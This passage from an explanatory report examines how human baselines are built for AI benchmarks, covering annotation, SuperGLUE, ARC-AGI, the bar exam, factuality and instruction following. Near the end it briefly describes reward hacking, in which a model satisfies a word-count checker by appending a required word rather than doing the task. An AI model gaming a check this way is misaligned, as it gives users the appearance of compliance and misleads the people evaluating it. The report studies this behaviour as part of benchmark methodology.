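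The group names also leave out important details. All 73 people were women aged 20 to 27, because Hartmann expected young women to be the best at this task, so even his crowdworkers were not typical adults. The crowdworkers who had told Prolific, the website that recruited them, that they had skills in "English language" scored no better than those who had not (68.5% compared with 69.0%). Hartmann suspects that many did not realise the category meant linguistics.

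Selecting the best people was also difficult. To imitate a researcher who hires only good assistants, Hartmann removed participants who did worse than chance on comments that needed extra context, then kept the more accurate half of the rest. The remaining 20 averaged 78.5%, less than the seven local students averaged without selection, and included only two of those students.

### Best individuals and majority votes

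The best score in a group exaggerates what the best person can do. If 73 people each had an 80% chance of labelling any comment in Hartmann's task correctly, and each labelled 48 comments, the top score would average about 92.5%, but the top scorer would probably get around 80% on a new set. Hartmann's best annotator made only about two mistakes and may really be exceptional, but a 95% confidence interval for her accuracy runs from roughly 86% to 99%. She also labelled only some of the comments given to the models. On those comments, the best model scored 89.9%, less than three comments behind her.

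The same effect appears whenever testers use the best of several attempts as the baseline. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems design experiments, had at least two experts attempt each task and took the best result. If experts' scores follow a normal distribution, the better of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of five is 1.16 above. Using more experts per task would therefore raise the baseline even if they were no more skilled. TasteVal's 24 experts had also spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field before they began, so a model that matches this baseline is probably better than a typical expert who hasn't prepared.

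A majority vote can raise the human score even more. If five people each have an 80% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.8)^3(0.2)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.8)^4(0.2) + (0.8)^5 = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.9421$$

The panel as a whole is right about 94% of the time, so a model with 90% accuracy would score 10 points higher than each member but about 4 points lower than the panel.

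The calculation depends heavily on people making their mistakes independently. If all five people know the same 80 answers out of 100 and make the same mistakes on the other 20, the panel also scores 80%. Voting lowers accuracy on questions that most people get wrong. If each person independently has a 40% chance of being right, and everyone who is wrong chooses the same wrong answer, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time. This matters for factuality because some false beliefs are very common.

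Hartmann's panel shows how much shared mistakes can lower a panel's accuracy. At least eight people voted on each comment, and individual voters averaged about 70% accuracy. If eight such voters made independent mistakes and chose at random between the two wrong labels, their combined accuracy would be about 95%. The real panel reached 86.2%. Some comments were probably hard for everyone, and many participants seem to have misread the same rule, labelling "everyone" and "no one" as references to anyone of a kind when the instructions said to treat them as plural.

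### The human baselines of SuperGLUE and SQuAD

SuperGLUE and SQuAD, two benchmarks on which models supposedly overtook people, used several of these methods. SuperGLUE is a set of ten language-understanding tasks, and SQuAD tests reading comprehension with questions about Wikipedia articles. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) traced how each human score was produced. The table lists some of the methods they found.

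| Task | Questions that people answered | How the testers calculated the human score | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiC: does a word mean the same in two sentences? | 300 of 1,400 (21%) | Average of four people's scores | Not stated |
| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | 500 of 3,000 (17%) | Majority vote of five | $17 |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 100 (3%) | Majority vote of five | $23.75 |
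| MultiRC: questions about several sentences | All 166 | Majority vote of four | Not stated |
| SQuAD1.1 | All | One person's answer checked against other people's | $9 |
| SQuAD2.0 | All | Majority vote, with 4.8 answers per question on average | $10.50 |

The lowest known pay rate was $3.60 an hour, for ReCoRD, a SuperGLUE reading task that requires common sense. Tedeschi and colleagues suggest that the low pay may partly explain why models beat people on it by a wide margin. This is plausible, but nobody tested it by repeating the task at higher pay.

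For BoolQ and five other SuperGLUE tasks, crowdworkers trained on 30 examples per task, and only those who scored at or above the median were admitted. The human baseline for these tasks is therefore a panel of five trained novices, while for WiC it is an individual with no training in lexicography. The leaderboard showed both in the same row as "human baselines".

That difference could change the size of a lead. People averaged 80.0% on WiC and the best of the five leading systems scored 77.7%, so people were 2.3 points ahead. If five such people had voted and made independent mistakes, they would have scored 94% and led by 16 points. (The real gain would probably be smaller, because some pairs of sentences are ambiguous to everyone.)

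Human scores measured on small subsets are also imprecise. On BoolQ, people scored 89.0% on 100 questions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 95%. The best system's score of 92.4% falls within that interval, so these results don't clearly show that the system did better than people.

Some of the official answers were also wrong. In one BoolQ item, the question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The official answer is yes, even though shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo according to the accompanying passage. A careful reader would be marked wrong, while a system trained on thousands of similar items may learn patterns that lead it to the official answer.

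The best systems scored higher than people on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks and on both versions of SQuAD. Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman performance, but that claiming people were still better would also require properly designed experiments. Their conclusion concerns the systems of early 2023, many of them trained specially for these tasks. The flaws are in the human scores, however, so they also affect comparisons of newer models with the same baselines.

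### ARC-AGI and the meaning of a 100% human score

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. In the first two versions, a test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The human baseline for the first version came from two people, who scored 97% and 98% on the hidden test set, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Their scores show that the puzzles are solvable, but are weak evidence of how well people in general would do.

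For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested 407 members of the public in person. Participants received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each puzzle they solved. The results give at least five different human scores:

| Human score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 60% | The human panel's average, as news reports gave it at launch |
| 62% | Share of attempts that succeeded, including attempts at puzzles later rejected |
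| 66% | Share of attempts that succeeded on the final set |
| 75% | Share of attempts that succeeded on the final set, with results grouped by task |
| 100% | Share of tasks that at least two people solved |

eWeek reported the 60% figure, and the others come from Chollet and colleagues. A model that scored 70% would be above three of these baselines and below two.

The 100% figure results from how the tasks were selected. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 technical report* explains that the foundation removed any task that fewer than two people had solved within two attempts. Around nine or ten people tried each task, so even very hard tasks could pass. If only 30% of people can solve a task, the chance that at least two out of ten will solve it is still 85%. For tasks with more than one test grid, a person who solved one grid counted as having solved the task.

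Nobody in the study attempted the whole benchmark, so nobody scored 100% on it. The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* says that, to its author's knowledge, no one has solved all 120 tasks in the set used to rank models. A model could beat the 60% average and still fail 47 of those tasks, even though at least two people solved each one.

In May 2025 the best models scored 3%, below all five human baselines, so the choice of baseline hardly mattered. Once models score between 60% and 100%, that choice determines whether they count as matching humans.

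Other benchmarks show the same gap between the average person and the group. *H-ARC* (2024) reports that for 98.8% of the public tasks in the first ARC-AGI, at least one of about ten online participants found the answer. On *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of analogies, people averaged 69%, but for 96% of the tasks, at least two people found the answer. One of the eight remaining tasks required Kepler's second law, about the speed of planets, and only one of the six people who tried it knew the law. A group of physics students would presumably have found it much easier.

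The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how few actions a player needs. ARC Prize changed the human baseline for each level from the second-best player to the median one, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels. With the median as the baseline, this means it usually needed fewer actions than a typical player. With the older baseline, it would mean it usually needed fewer actions than almost everyone in a group of about ten.

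### GPT-4's bar exam result

The best-known human comparison in the GPT-4 announcement was its score "around the top 10%" on a simulated version of the bar exam, which American law graduates must pass to practise. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, with half the points for multiple-choice questions and half for essays. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) accepted that score for the sake of argument and asked which test-takers GPT-4 had outscored.

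OpenAI had not explained how it calculated the percentile, and the exam's organisers do not publish percentiles. Martínez found that the claim matched a chart from the February sitting in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. He then estimated GPT-4's percentile among three other groups.

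| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's answers and marks are the same in every row. Its rank drops from the top tenth to slightly below the middle because it is compared with stronger candidates.

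The last row follows from the one above it. Martínez assumed that first-time candidates' scores follow a normal distribution, with an average of 287.6. About 62% of them would then score below 298, and about 31% would score below 270, the most common pass mark. Removing those who failed leaves 69% of candidates, of whom GPT-4 beat

$$\frac{0.62 - 0.31}{1 - 0.31} \approx 0.45$$

(The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile instead, which is the figure in Martínez's conversion table for a score of 300.)

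The right comparison group depends on the claim. According to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez told a legal education course that first-time candidates seemed the most accurate comparison, but that if the percentile was meant to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers, the group should be those who passed. First-time candidates are a sensible default because including repeat candidates counts some weaker people more than once.

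Even the last row provides little information about practising lawyers. Candidates gain nothing from scoring far above the pass mark, so their scores may understate what they could do. A lawyer who qualified 20 years ago might also do worse than a recent graduate on an exam of general legal rules, but be far better at advising a client.

The essay results are less certain than the others because the people who graded GPT-4's essays had no official marking guide and no training as bar examiners. Martínez calculated that if the true essay score were 9 points lower, it would fall below the 5th percentile of essay scores among people who passed the exam. But OpenAI's simpler claim, that GPT-4 passed, does not depend on which test-takers it is compared with. Its score of 298 is 28 points above the usual pass mark.

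### Are experts always the right standard?

One view is that models should be compared only with experts, because beating people who cannot do a task, such as the MMLU crowdworkers, proves very little. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* makes the milder claim that expert performance is often the most informative baseline. It also asks testers to state the experts' qualifications, explain how they recruited the experts, and disclose if all of them came from one research group.

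Experts are clearly the right comparison when the question is whether a model has an expert's abilities, as in tests of dangerous knowledge, but their expertise must be in the subject being tested. A doctorate in chemistry, for example, would be little help in predicting the result of an experiment on bird migration. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests predictions of how scientific experiments will turn out, matched each participant to questions in their own area. Almost three quarters of the participants had doctorates.

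For many other claims, it is better to compare the model with whoever would otherwise do the task. Hartmann wanted to know whether a model could replace a student assistant, so the students' 80.8% is his most relevant baseline. A model that scored 85% would be a useful replacement even though the best annotator scored far higher. A law firm might compare a model with its junior lawyers, but a tenant who cannot afford a lawyer would otherwise write to the landlord alone, so a letter worse than a lawyer's could still be much better than the tenant's own.

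The same question explains why the human comparison group differs in later sections. The SAFE study of fact-checking compares a model with crowd raters, and the delegation study compares models with paid human agents. Both groups are people who might otherwise do the work.

For some tasks, it is also unclear who would count as an expert. *GAIN* (2026) presents situations in which following a rule may conflict with a goal, and the respondent chooses whether to comply, deviate or escalate the decision. Its human baseline comes from crowdworkers aged 23 or over with work experience, seven for each of 1,200 scenarios. No qualification makes someone an authority on when to break a workplace rule, but people with jobs do face such decisions. Many unethical requests also have no obvious experts to judge them, though some, such as a request for help with a nerve agent, need a specialist to recognise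 the danger.

Comparing a model with the people who would otherwise do the task can set too low a standard, because those people may do it badly. If a company pays its content moderators so little that they rush and miss half of all threats, a model that also misses half has matched them. That may justify replacing them to save money, but it would be a poor reason to call the model safe. In such cases the claim also needs a fixed standard, like the pass mark on the bar exam.

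A score can also miss part of the work the replaced person did. Hartmann's annotators lost marks when they disagreed with his instructions about "everyone" and "no one", while the models tended to apply the instructions as written. But the annotators' comments showed him that his categories were inconsistent, and he revised them for future work.

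## Factuality: comparing the errors of models and people

Factuality covers several abilities, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. Benchmarks measure at least four:

- Answering from memory, such as giving a chemical's boiling point without looking it up.
- Resisting common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.
- Staying faithful to a supplied document, such as summarising a contract without inventing terms.
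- Getting each claim right in a long text, such as a biography.

Well-known benchmarks for memory, misconceptions and long texts each compare models with people, but the people could all look things up, while most of the models could not.

### Answering from memory

SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark, has 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI made it. An annotator wrote each question and its answer, with a link to a web page that supported the answer. A second annotator then answered the question independently. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and at least one of four OpenAI models got it wrong.

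As a final check, a third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions and matched the answer key on 94.4% of them. This mainly shows that the answer key is reliable. It is not a suitable human baseline, because the annotator looked up the answers and cited sources for them. Very few people could say from memory whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985.

Even as a measure of how well people look things up, the figure needs correcting. Wei and colleagues examined the 56 answers that didn't match the key:

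| Reason for the mismatch | Answers |
|---|---|
| The annotator was right and the automatic grader was wrong | 15 |
| The question or the key was at fault, for example because reputable sources disagreed | 28 |
| The annotator gave an incomplete answer | 7 |
| The annotator contradicted the source they had cited | 6 |

Only 13 of the 1,000 answers were clearly the annotator's mistakes. Correcting the grader's 15 errors raises the score to 95.9%, and also leaving out the 28 faulty questions raises it to 98.7%. A fair comparison would make the same corrections for the model, which also loses marks on faulty questions.

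The best model in OpenAI's original test, o1-preview, answered 42.7% of the questions correctly. That result is now out of date. It also isn't comparable with the 94.4%, because the model relied on memory while the person could search the web. A sound comparison would give a search engine to both or to neither.

A newer test of memory is part of FACTS, a set of four factuality benchmarks from Google. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard*) collected 2,104 questions on topics that users ask about and that can be answered from Wikipedia, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. They kept only questions that five openly available models had all failed to answer. Three annotators then checked each answer, again using the web.

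Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 76.4%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 63.2%. Both are Google models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the draft answers and marked the responses. Cheng and colleagues found that a mixed panel of judges, including models from OpenAI and xAI, gave the same ranking, but that check would not reveal any advantage Gemini gained from supplying the drafts.

The results cover 15 models and no people, so they can't show that models match people. Adding people could bias the comparison in their favour, because Google chose the questions for being hard for models, and people might find them no harder than other obscure trivia.

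### Abstention and the cost of errors

Accuracy gives no credit for abstention, which means declining to answer because you don't know. An honest "I don't know" earns the same zero as a confident mistake. Suppose a model answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. A person gets 45 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on the other 45. Which of them did better depends on the measure:

| Measure | Model | Person |
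|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 60% | 45% |
| Accuracy on the questions attempted | 60% | 82% |
| F-score, a type of average of the two rows above | 60% | 58% |
| Points, if each error costs 1 point | 20 | 35 |
| Points, if each error costs 9 points | −300 | −45 |

The last two rows use a rule that Wei and colleagues suggest. If $C$ is the number of correct answers, $W$ the number of wrong ones and $p$ the cost of an error, then

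$$\text{score} = C - pW$$

If the penalty for each error is $p$ points, the model scores $60 - 40p$ and the person scores $45 - 10p$. The model scores higher if the penalty is less than half a point, and the person scores higher if it is more. With a penalty of 9 points, both would have scored higher by abstaining on everything, which gives a score of zero.

The penalty also determines when it makes sense to answer. Someone whose chance of being right is $c$ gains on average only if $c - p(1-c) > 0$, which means

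$$c > \frac{p}{1+p}$$

If a correct answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 1, answering raises your expected score only when you are more than 50% sure. Raising the penalty to 9 points raises that threshold to 90%. A quiz about film stars could reasonably use the first penalty, while a pharmacist answering questions about drug doses should use something closer to the second.

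The person in the example may know as much as the model. If the testers had required an answer to every question, and a third of the person's 45 extra guesses had been right, the person would also have finished with 60 right and 40 wrong. All of the difference could therefore come from willingness to guess. To separate knowledge from caution, testers need to tell the model and the people the same thing about how errors are penalized.

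Abstention affects even comparisons between models. Cheng and colleagues report how often each model declined to answer their memory questions. The table counts every other answer that was not correct as wrong and deducts a point for it.

| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 22.2% | 54.2 |
| o3 | 57.0% | 1.9% | 41.1% | 15.9 |
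| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 31.0% | 24.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5% | 14.0% | 55.5% | −25.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 16.4% | −0.4 |

o3 is slightly more accurate than GPT-5 but falls almost 9 points behind once errors have a cost. GPT-5 mini answers about half as many questions correctly as Claude 4.5 Opus, yet finishes almost 25 points ahead because it declines two questions in three. These are models from 2025 and their developers have since released newer ones, but a comparison between a model and people could reverse in the same way.

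### Common misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions about things that many people get wrong, on subjects including health, law and conspiracy theories. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version of GPT-3 tested replied that a mirror is a piece of glass and that you can't see anything in a smashed one, while the largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck.

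Lin and colleagues found that the largest model in each family they tested was generally less truthful than the smaller ones. They suggest that larger models learn their training text better, including the superstitions in it.

The often-quoted human baseline of 94% comes from one participant, a researcher from outside the team, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested limit of two minutes each. Lin and colleagues marked 6% of the answers false. The 95% confidence interval, which reflects only the sampling of questions, is about 91% to 97%. With one participant, there is no way to tell how much other people's scores would differ.

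The participant's main job was to check the questions by showing how often an independent reader might disagree with the official answers. Lin and colleagues suspected that some of the disagreements were mistakes the participant made for lack of time. A careful researcher might therefore score above 94%, but a typical adult without the internet would probably score lower, since the questions are about myths that many adults believe. A model that scores 94% has matched one researcher with a web browser, but the score doesn't show whether it is as resistant to myths as the public.

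Lin and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it avoided asserting anything false. Because "No comment" meets that standard, they also recorded whether each answer was informative.

| | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| Human participant | 94% | 87% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), prompted to be truthful | 58% | 21% |
| UnifiedQA (60 million parameters) | 58% | 8% |

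A tiny model tied with the best model on truthfulness, largely because its answers contained less useful information. The column that combines truthfulness and usefulness is a better basis for claiming parity with humans, because a model can't score well on it by giving noncommittal answers.

All of these model scores are old, and they partly reflect how the questions were chosen and written. Lin and colleagues discarded draft questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which left 437, and wrote another 380 using what they had learned from testing it. Newer models' scores may instead be inflated, since the questions have been public since 2021 and may have appeared in their training text. Scores on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version are not comparable with the 94% for written answers.

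### Supplied documents and web searches

A model can accurately summarise a report on a subject it has very little information about. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of accuracy by giving a model a document and a request that it can answer from the document alone. A response that adds facts from elsewhere fails, even if they are true.

Cheng and colleagues reran the test with improved judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score in the main results, 74.2%, while the newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%. People wrote the requests, but the results include no human scores, so it is unclear whether an office worker would score higher or lower than 74.2%.

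A human baseline for this test would be among the easier ones to collect. By design, the prompts don't require expert knowledge, mathematics or creative writing, so ordinary professionals could attempt them. Testers could give people the same documents and instructions and have the same judges mark the replies. The main difficulty would be reading time, because the longest documents run to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 24,000 English words, which would take most people well over an hour to read. People given ten minutes per document would probably make many more mistakes than people given an afternoon.

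In the suite's search benchmark, every model uses the same search engine to answer questions that need several steps, such as finding the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.8% of the questions correctly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet declined to answer 22.2% and answered 69.8% correctly, or 89.7% of those it attempted.

Three people used Google to check every answer in this benchmark. Cheng and colleagues kept a question only if all three judged its answer correct, so any human score based on those checks would be 100% by construction, much like the 100% human score on ARC-AGI-2. The checkers also saw the proposed answer, and checking an answer is far easier than finding one.

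### The accuracy of long texts

A long text usually mixes true and false claims, so marking it simply right or wrong loses most of the information. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, divide a text into short statements that each contain one piece of information, then check each against a source such as Wikipedia. If $A_y$ is the set of statements in a text $y$, its score is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y}\mathbf{1}\{a \text{ is supported by the source}\}$$

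If 24 of a biography's 30 statements are supported, it scores 80%. A model's overall score is the average for the texts it writes. Requests it declines are not counted.

When annotators checked model-written biographies by hand, ChatGPT scored 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. ChatGPT could therefore score above or below human writers, depending on whom the biographies are about.

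In a second experiment, Min and colleagues used an automatic checker to rate human-written and model-written biographies of 500 other people. All 12 language models were "substantially less factual than humans". But the human-written biographies came from DBPedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and were not written for the test. The checker also compared the biographies with Wikipedia.

The human baseline is therefore almost a copy of the text used to check it. Min and colleagues point out that PerplexityAI would have scored 100% if it had copied the right Wikipedia page, and the same applies to the human biographies. Any shortfall in the human score would come mostly from the checker's mistakes or from differences between editions of Wikipedia. The result shows that the models of 2023 were less accurate than edited reference text, but not that they were less accurate than a person writing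 a biography from memory, or even a freelancer with an hour and a search engine.

Checking claims against Wikipedia also favours the human texts, because a model is marked down for true facts that Wikipedia omits, and a biography taken from Wikipedia can hardly contain such facts. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 claims that ChatGPT had made about obscure people and Wikipedia didn't support, and found that three were true.

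Length matters too, because the human biographies averaged 29 statements and GPT-4's averaged 61. If 95% of the statements were true in a text of 29 and 85% in a text of 61, the shorter text would contain about 28 true statements and 1 false one, and the longer text about 52 true and 9 false. Most readers would prefer the shorter text as a reference, though someone looking for leads to check might prefer the longer one.

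DBPedia had no biography for 11% of the 500 people, and Min and colleagues counted those as abstentions. GPT-4 declined to write one about as often (12%), but the similarity means little, because a biography can be missing from a database without anyone having decided they knew too little to write it.

### SAFE and the claim of superhuman fact-checking

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind described a language model as "superhuman" at checking claims, which is a different task from making them. Their Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE) uses a language model to split a text into individual facts. For each fact, the model sends queries to Google Search and assesses whether the results support it.

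According to VentureBeat, the researchers compared SAFE's ratings with those of crowd annotators on about 16,000 facts, and the two agreed on 72%. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76.

If those 100 disputed facts are typical, SAFE was more accurate than the annotators by at least 14 percentage points. SAFE alone was right on about 21% of all the facts (76% of the 28% in dispute), and the annotators alone were right on at most 7%. The 95% confidence interval for the 76% runs from about 68% to 84%, so SAFE's lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

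The audit doesn't show how accurate SAFE or the annotators were overall, because both could be wrong when they agreed. If every rating they agreed on was correct, SAFE was right on about 93% of the facts and the annotators on at most 79%. If a tenth of those ratings were wrong, the figures fall to about 86% and 72%.

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the field's claims, objected that "superhuman" here might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker". He said that would be like calling 1985 chess software superhuman. VentureBeat agreed that the test needed expert fact-checkers and asked for details of the annotators' qualifications, pay and methods. Its article includes no reply from the researchers.

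Marcus is right to object to the word "superhuman". A professional who rated 95% of the facts correctly would beat SAFE even if every rating SAFE shared with the crowd annotators was correct, and the study did not test any professionals. But the crowd annotators are a sensible comparison for the more modest question of whether a developer can use SAFE in their place. SAFE was more accurate than they were and cost about a twentieth as much.

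Neither result shows that a model's own statements are reliable. The same researchers used SAFE to rate long answers from 13 language models, and even the best made a significant number of false claims. SAFE also had a search engine, so the test is weak evidence of the model's own knowledge.

### Amodei's comparison of hallucination rates

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, was asked about hallucinations in May 2025 at Code with Claude, the company's first developer event. He said that the answer depends on how you measure it, but he suspected that models "probably hallucinate less than humans", though "in more surprising ways". Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) quotes him from a TechCrunch report.

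The headline presented as a finding what Amodei only suspected. He also qualified it in other ways. Models remain prone to errors in open-ended tasks, according to Business Today, and Digital Watch's *Anthropic defends AI despite hallucinations* reports that he thought the confident tone of their errors might be a problem. He argued that people such as broadcasters and politicians often make mistakes too, which is true but doesn't provide an error rate.

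Business Today also describes stronger evidence, reporting that Amodei told the VivaTech trade fair in Paris about internal tests in which Claude models outperformed people on factual quizzes. But the article appeared on 26 May 2025, before the fair, which VivaTech (2025) had announced for 11 to 14 June. Amodei may have made the remarks elsewhere, but the article gives no scores, number of participants or description of the questions, so it is weak evidence that such tests took place, let alone of what they showed.

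His proviso about measurement matters because either models or people could hallucinate less, depending on the test. On SimpleQA in 2024, GPT-4o gave a wrong answer to 60.8% of the questions and declined only 1%. Most people wouldn't know the answer to a SimpleQA question such as who won the Rosenblatt Award, and would say so, so their hallucination rate and their accuracy would both be close to zero. On questions about popular myths, the same people might confidently repeat errors that a current model avoids.

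The result can also depend on whether errors are counted per claim or per answer. Suppose a model makes 3 false claims in an answer with 60 claims and a person makes 2 in an answer with 20. The model has the lower rate per claim (5% compared with 10%), but its answer contains more errors. A direct test of Amodei's suspicion would need to give models and people the same questions and tools, count confident false statements separately from hedged ones, and report errors per claim and per answer.

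Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, regards hallucinations as a major obstacle to artificial general intelligence, and Digital Watch presents him as disagreeing with Amodei on this. The two views don't conflict over error rates, because a model could make fewer errors than people overall and still make a few so strange that nobody could rely on it alone.

### When equal error rates are not enough

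Suppose a person and a model each make 5 errors in every 100 claims. Readers notice 3 of the person's errors and 1 of the model's, so 2 of the person's errors and 4 of the model's go uncorrected. To do no more damage than the person, the model would have to make only 2.5 errors, or half as many. More generally, if $e$ is the error rate, $d$ the share of errors that someone detects and $h$ the average harm from an undetected error, the expected harm per claim is

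$$e(1-d)h$$

Equal values of $e$ are sufficient only if $d$ and $h$ are also about equal, or if the differences cancel out.

Models' errors may be hard to detect. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* argues that obvious hallucinations are becoming rarer, while plausible citations and mostly correct summaries still get past users. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a New York Times editors' note about one such error. An AI tool had presented its summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation, and the newspaper printed it as his own words. The summary may have been a fair account of his views, which would have made the false quotation harder to spot.

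The usual signs of care, such as citations, are also less informative than they seem. In the sample of PerplexityAI's biographies that Min and colleagues checked, 36.0% of the supported sentences and 37.6% of the unsupported ones had citations, so citations would not have helped a reader tell them apart. The product has changed since 2023, but the test would be easy to repeat.

None of this evidence includes a comparison with people. Journalists misquoted politicians before they had language models, and people also cite sources that don't support their claims. Testers could measure the difference by planting real errors by people and by models in similar texts, hiding who wrote what, and recording how often the same readers catch each kind.

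#### Confidence

An error does less damage if the speaker expresses doubt about the statement. A well-calibrated speaker who claims to be 75% sure is right 75% of the time, so listeners know which statements to check. Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in each SimpleQA answer. The models were right more often when they stated higher confidence, but they consistently overstated their chances of being right.

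Benchmarks score expressions of uncertainty differently. TruthfulQA counts them as truthful. SimpleQA marks an answer wrong if it contradicts the answer key in any way, even if the speaker adds "I am not totally sure". A person who hedges a lot could therefore look better than a model on TruthfulQA but no better on SimpleQA. People are often overconfident too, so a comparison would need to ask both people and models how confident they are.

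#### Kinds of error

Models and people also differ in what they leave out. Axios describes a study at Yale School of Medicine in which first-year medical students revised their clinical notes with the help of AI drafts. The drafts often omitted important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted. A note without such details may contain no false statements, so it could score 100% on a measure like FActScore.

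Another difference is how errors spread. Doctors have different gaps in their knowledge, so a second opinion will often expose a mistake. If a thousand doctors consult the same model, it may give many of them the same wrong answer, and asking it again may not help. Shared mistakes already limit what a majority vote among people can correct, and reliance on one model could make this problem worse. But a developer who finds such an error can correct it for everyone at once. Some errors typical of models are also easy to catch automatically. For example, a program can check whether a cited court case exists much faster than a clerk can.

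For some uses, an equal error rate is enough. If a publisher checks every claim against its source, regardless of who wrote it, plausible errors are unlikely to get through, and the writer's overall error rate matters most.

Most readers don't check that thoroughly, and how much they check depends on how much they trust the writer. Axios warns that people might stop checking if AI is accurate often enough. Suppose a model makes 10 errors in 100 claims and wary users catch half, leaving 5. A better version makes only 6 errors, but its users have stopped checking, so all 6 remain.

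## Steerability: what a human comparison could mean

Anyone comparing the steerability of models and humans first has to specify what kind of instruction they mean, because instructions can be about almost anything, whereas a factual question usually has one right answer for both. Researchers use "steerability" for at least three abilities, each with a different human counterpart.

| Ability | Example of a request | Human counterpart |
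|---|---|---|
| Meeting explicit constraints | "Use fewer than 400 words and no bullet points" | An assistant following instructions |
| Adjusting a quality by a requested amount | "Make this slightly more formal" | An editor |
| Adopting a persona or viewpoint | "Answer as a retired nurse would" | An actor, the person imitated, or a member of the group portrayed |

A careful legal assistant may be a terrible actor, so a model that matches the legal assistant does not necessarily match people at steerability in general.

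### Explicit constraints

An explicit constraint is a requirement that a reader could mark as met or not met, such as a word limit. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and Graf, 2025) gives the example "mention the word 'abrakadabra' at least 3 times". A program can check this by counting, so explicit constraints are the easiest kind of steerability to score.

IFEval, a 2023 benchmark, has 541 prompts and 25 types of checkable constraint. According to *The Compliance Gap* (2026), leading models failed 20% to 40% of IFEval's formatting instructions. Higher scores on such tests don't necessarily mean that models have become better at following instructions in general. Pyatkin and colleagues found that most models had overfitted to a small set of constraints from existing benchmarks and struggled with 58 new ones.

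*ComplexIF* (2026), which tested 14 models on conversations with several turns, reports that most models pass about a third as often with three constraints as with one. A model that passes 41% of the time with one constraint would pass about 14% of the time with three. If it met or missed each constraint independently, it would pass only 7% of the time (0.41 cubed), so it probably tends to miss several constraints in the same response.

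These scores all compare models with one another. A brief search found no instruction-following benchmark from 2025 or 2026 that had tested people on the same items, so human baselines appear to be rare, although a longer search might find some. It is hard to guess whether people or models would score higher, because the instructions vary so much in difficulty. Almost anyone can answer only yes or no, but few people could write a 300-word story without the letter "e" at the first attempt. Scores would also depend on whether people had a word counter, how much time they had, and whether they had practised on the same types of constraint as the models.

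A response can also pass the check without doing what the user wanted. If a model wrote a story and then added "abrakadabra" three times at the end, a program that counts words would accept it. A human assistant would probably realise that the word was meant to be part of the story. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) explains that some benchmarks instead use a language model as the judge. Such a judge can take account of meaning, but it also makes mistakes.

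Neither method works for an instruction about how to do the task. *The Compliance Gap* points out that following the instruction "read each file individually" leaves no trace in the finished text. To compare a model with a human assistant, testers would need a log of the model's actions and something like a screen recording of the assistant's.

### Adjusting a quality by a requested amount

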